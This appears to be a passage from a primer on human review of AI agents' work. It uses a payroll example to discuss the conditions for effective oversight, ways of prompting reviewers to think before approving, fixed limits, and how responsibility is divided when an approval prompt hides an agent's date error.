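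Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 4. An agent that measures only the third fly also reports 4, but it would have reported 2 if it had picked the first fly, or 6 if it had picked the last. A reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent used a sound method or got the right answer by luck.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

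- **Knowledge:** the reviewer understands the agent's abilities, limits and likely failures.
- **Observation:** the reviewer can see and interpret the steps and assumptions behind a result.
- **Control:** the reviewer can direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or data.
- **Timely intervention:** the reviewer can pause, correct or reverse the work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed focused on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

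Reviewers can sometimes observe more of an agent's work without being shown more data. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. Checking the plot was much quicker than reading a log, but it could miss some errors. For example, when an agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently, every label can shift by one frame while the plot still looks plausible.

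The fieldwork shows why each condition matters, but it doesn't test whether reviewers who have all four catch more errors. The scientists were also examining finished runs of tasks they had designed themselves, and they had no payday deadline to meet. Passi co-wrote this primer, the article by Mitchell and colleagues, and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

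### Stating reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to make a reviewer think before an important decision. One is pre-commitment, in which reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The other is a reasoning probe, which is a question in the prompt, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

Pre-commitment seems the more effective of the two against automation bias, because the reviewer forms a view before the agent's answer can influence it. Someone who has already seen the answer may look only for a reason to agree. But pre-commitment suits only decisions that the reviewer could make without the agent. An accounts clerk can look up a supplier's bank details, but few users could write a long shell command to compare with the agent's.

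Some experimental evidence supports the general approach. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on nutrition, including having them decide first. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these methods than when they received the advice with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so companies that compete on convenience may be reluctant to adopt those designs.

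Mitchell and colleagues also cite *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) to support reasoning probes. It concerns AI plans for writing tasks, which are closer to an agent's work than food advice is. Neither experiment involved approving changes to live records.

The question probably needs to be specific, because "Why do you approve this?" invites a general answer, like the general checks that missed defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

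### A change to a payroll record

Suppose an employee is moving from 37.5 hours a week to 30 on 1 December, which will reduce her monthly pay from £3,000 to £2,400. An agent reads her manager's letter about the change and mistakenly enters the new hours in the payroll program with a start date of 1 November, which would cost her £600 on the next payday. An office worker receives the prompt "Change weekly hours from 37.5 to 30. Approve?" The hours are correct and the prompt doesn't show the start date, so the office worker approves.

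The table shows what the office worker would need under Passi and Singh's four conditions.

| Condition | In the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing that a change of hours needs a start date and that the agent can misread dates |
| Observation | Seeing the start date, the effect on the next payslip and the relevant line of the letter together |
| Control | Being able to correct the date, or to restrict the agent to preparing drafts |
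| Timely intervention | Receiving the request early enough to ask the manager, with authority to hold the change |

Under IMDA's advice, a person should review this change because the agent is editing sensitive data. The organisation might also ask the office worker for a written justification, but the worker could write "Matches the manager's letter" after comparing only the hours. It would be better to ask "What start date does the letter give?", because the worker can't answer that from the prompt alone.

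With pre-commitment, the office worker would read the letter first and enter the hours and start date, and a program would compare them with the agent's entries. This would expose the wrong month unless both had made the same mistake. The worker would also have to redo much of the work that the agent was meant to save. At two minutes each, 200 changes a month would take nearly seven hours. An employer could reserve the check for changes that reduce someone's pay or redirect it to a new bank account.

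Fixed limits can stop some errors without a reviewer. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use particular employee records and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and records it in a tamper-proof log. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them.

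These limits would stop an agent from adding a bonus large enough to take the total over the ceiling. A ceiling alone would not stop the start-date mistake, because underpaying someone by £600 lowers the total. The employer would also need a rule that flags any unexpected fall in pay, and a person who could find out whether the fall was intended.

### Accountability when the catch rate is low

Even if the office workers at this company stop only about one wrong change in seven, close to the rate for Anthropic's testers, the company could still have good reasons to keep people in charge of payroll decisions. An employee whose pay is short needs someone who can explain what happened and has the authority to correct it. A human decision also makes it harder for the company to treat a pay cut as something the software did. Some decisions, such as whether to cut a person's hours, are questions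 of fairness and business need more than of spotting errors, and a manager should have to answer for them.

IMDA similarly holds that the organisations that use agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. But most of these reasons don't require someone to approve each change. IMDA recommends linking every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also describes a report-writing system at PwC Singapore, where a named owner is responsible for ensuring appropriate use and suitable human oversight. A payroll manager could have the same responsibility, answer complaints and reverse mistakes, while office workers approve only the changes they can judge. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to have a responsible owner than to have approval prompts.

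The main objection is that an approval step can shift blame to someone who had no real chance of preventing the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company or its technology. Passi and Singh apply the idea to users who must supervise agents without adequate knowledge, observation or control.

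In the payroll case, the log might show only that the office worker approved the change at 14:03. An investigator who read nothing else could easily blame the office worker, even though the prompt left out the start date. The employer would be in a worse position if it had tested its reviewers and found that they missed six errors in seven, because it would have knowingly relied on a weak safeguard.

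The office worker would still deserve some criticism if the date and the letter had been on the screen and there had been time to read them, but the worker didn't look. The four conditions are a reasonable way to divide responsibility. If the prompt omitted the date, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or accepted the prompt. If the request arrived two minutes before the payroll deadline, the fault lies with whoever set the schedule. If the office worker noticed the error but had no power to hold the change, the fault lies with the employer.

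A reviewer's written reasons can protect them or be used against them. A note saying "The request doesn't show a start date" would help the office worker later, but "Matches the manager's letter" would look like a false claim to have checked everything. The record should therefore include the reviewer's answer, exactly what was on the screen, how long they had and which evidence they opened. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to incident records, and the right to an independent review, before they adopt an agent. Without those records, the office worker may be unable to prove that the date was missing. The employee should get her £600 in any case, without waiting for the company to decide who was at fault.
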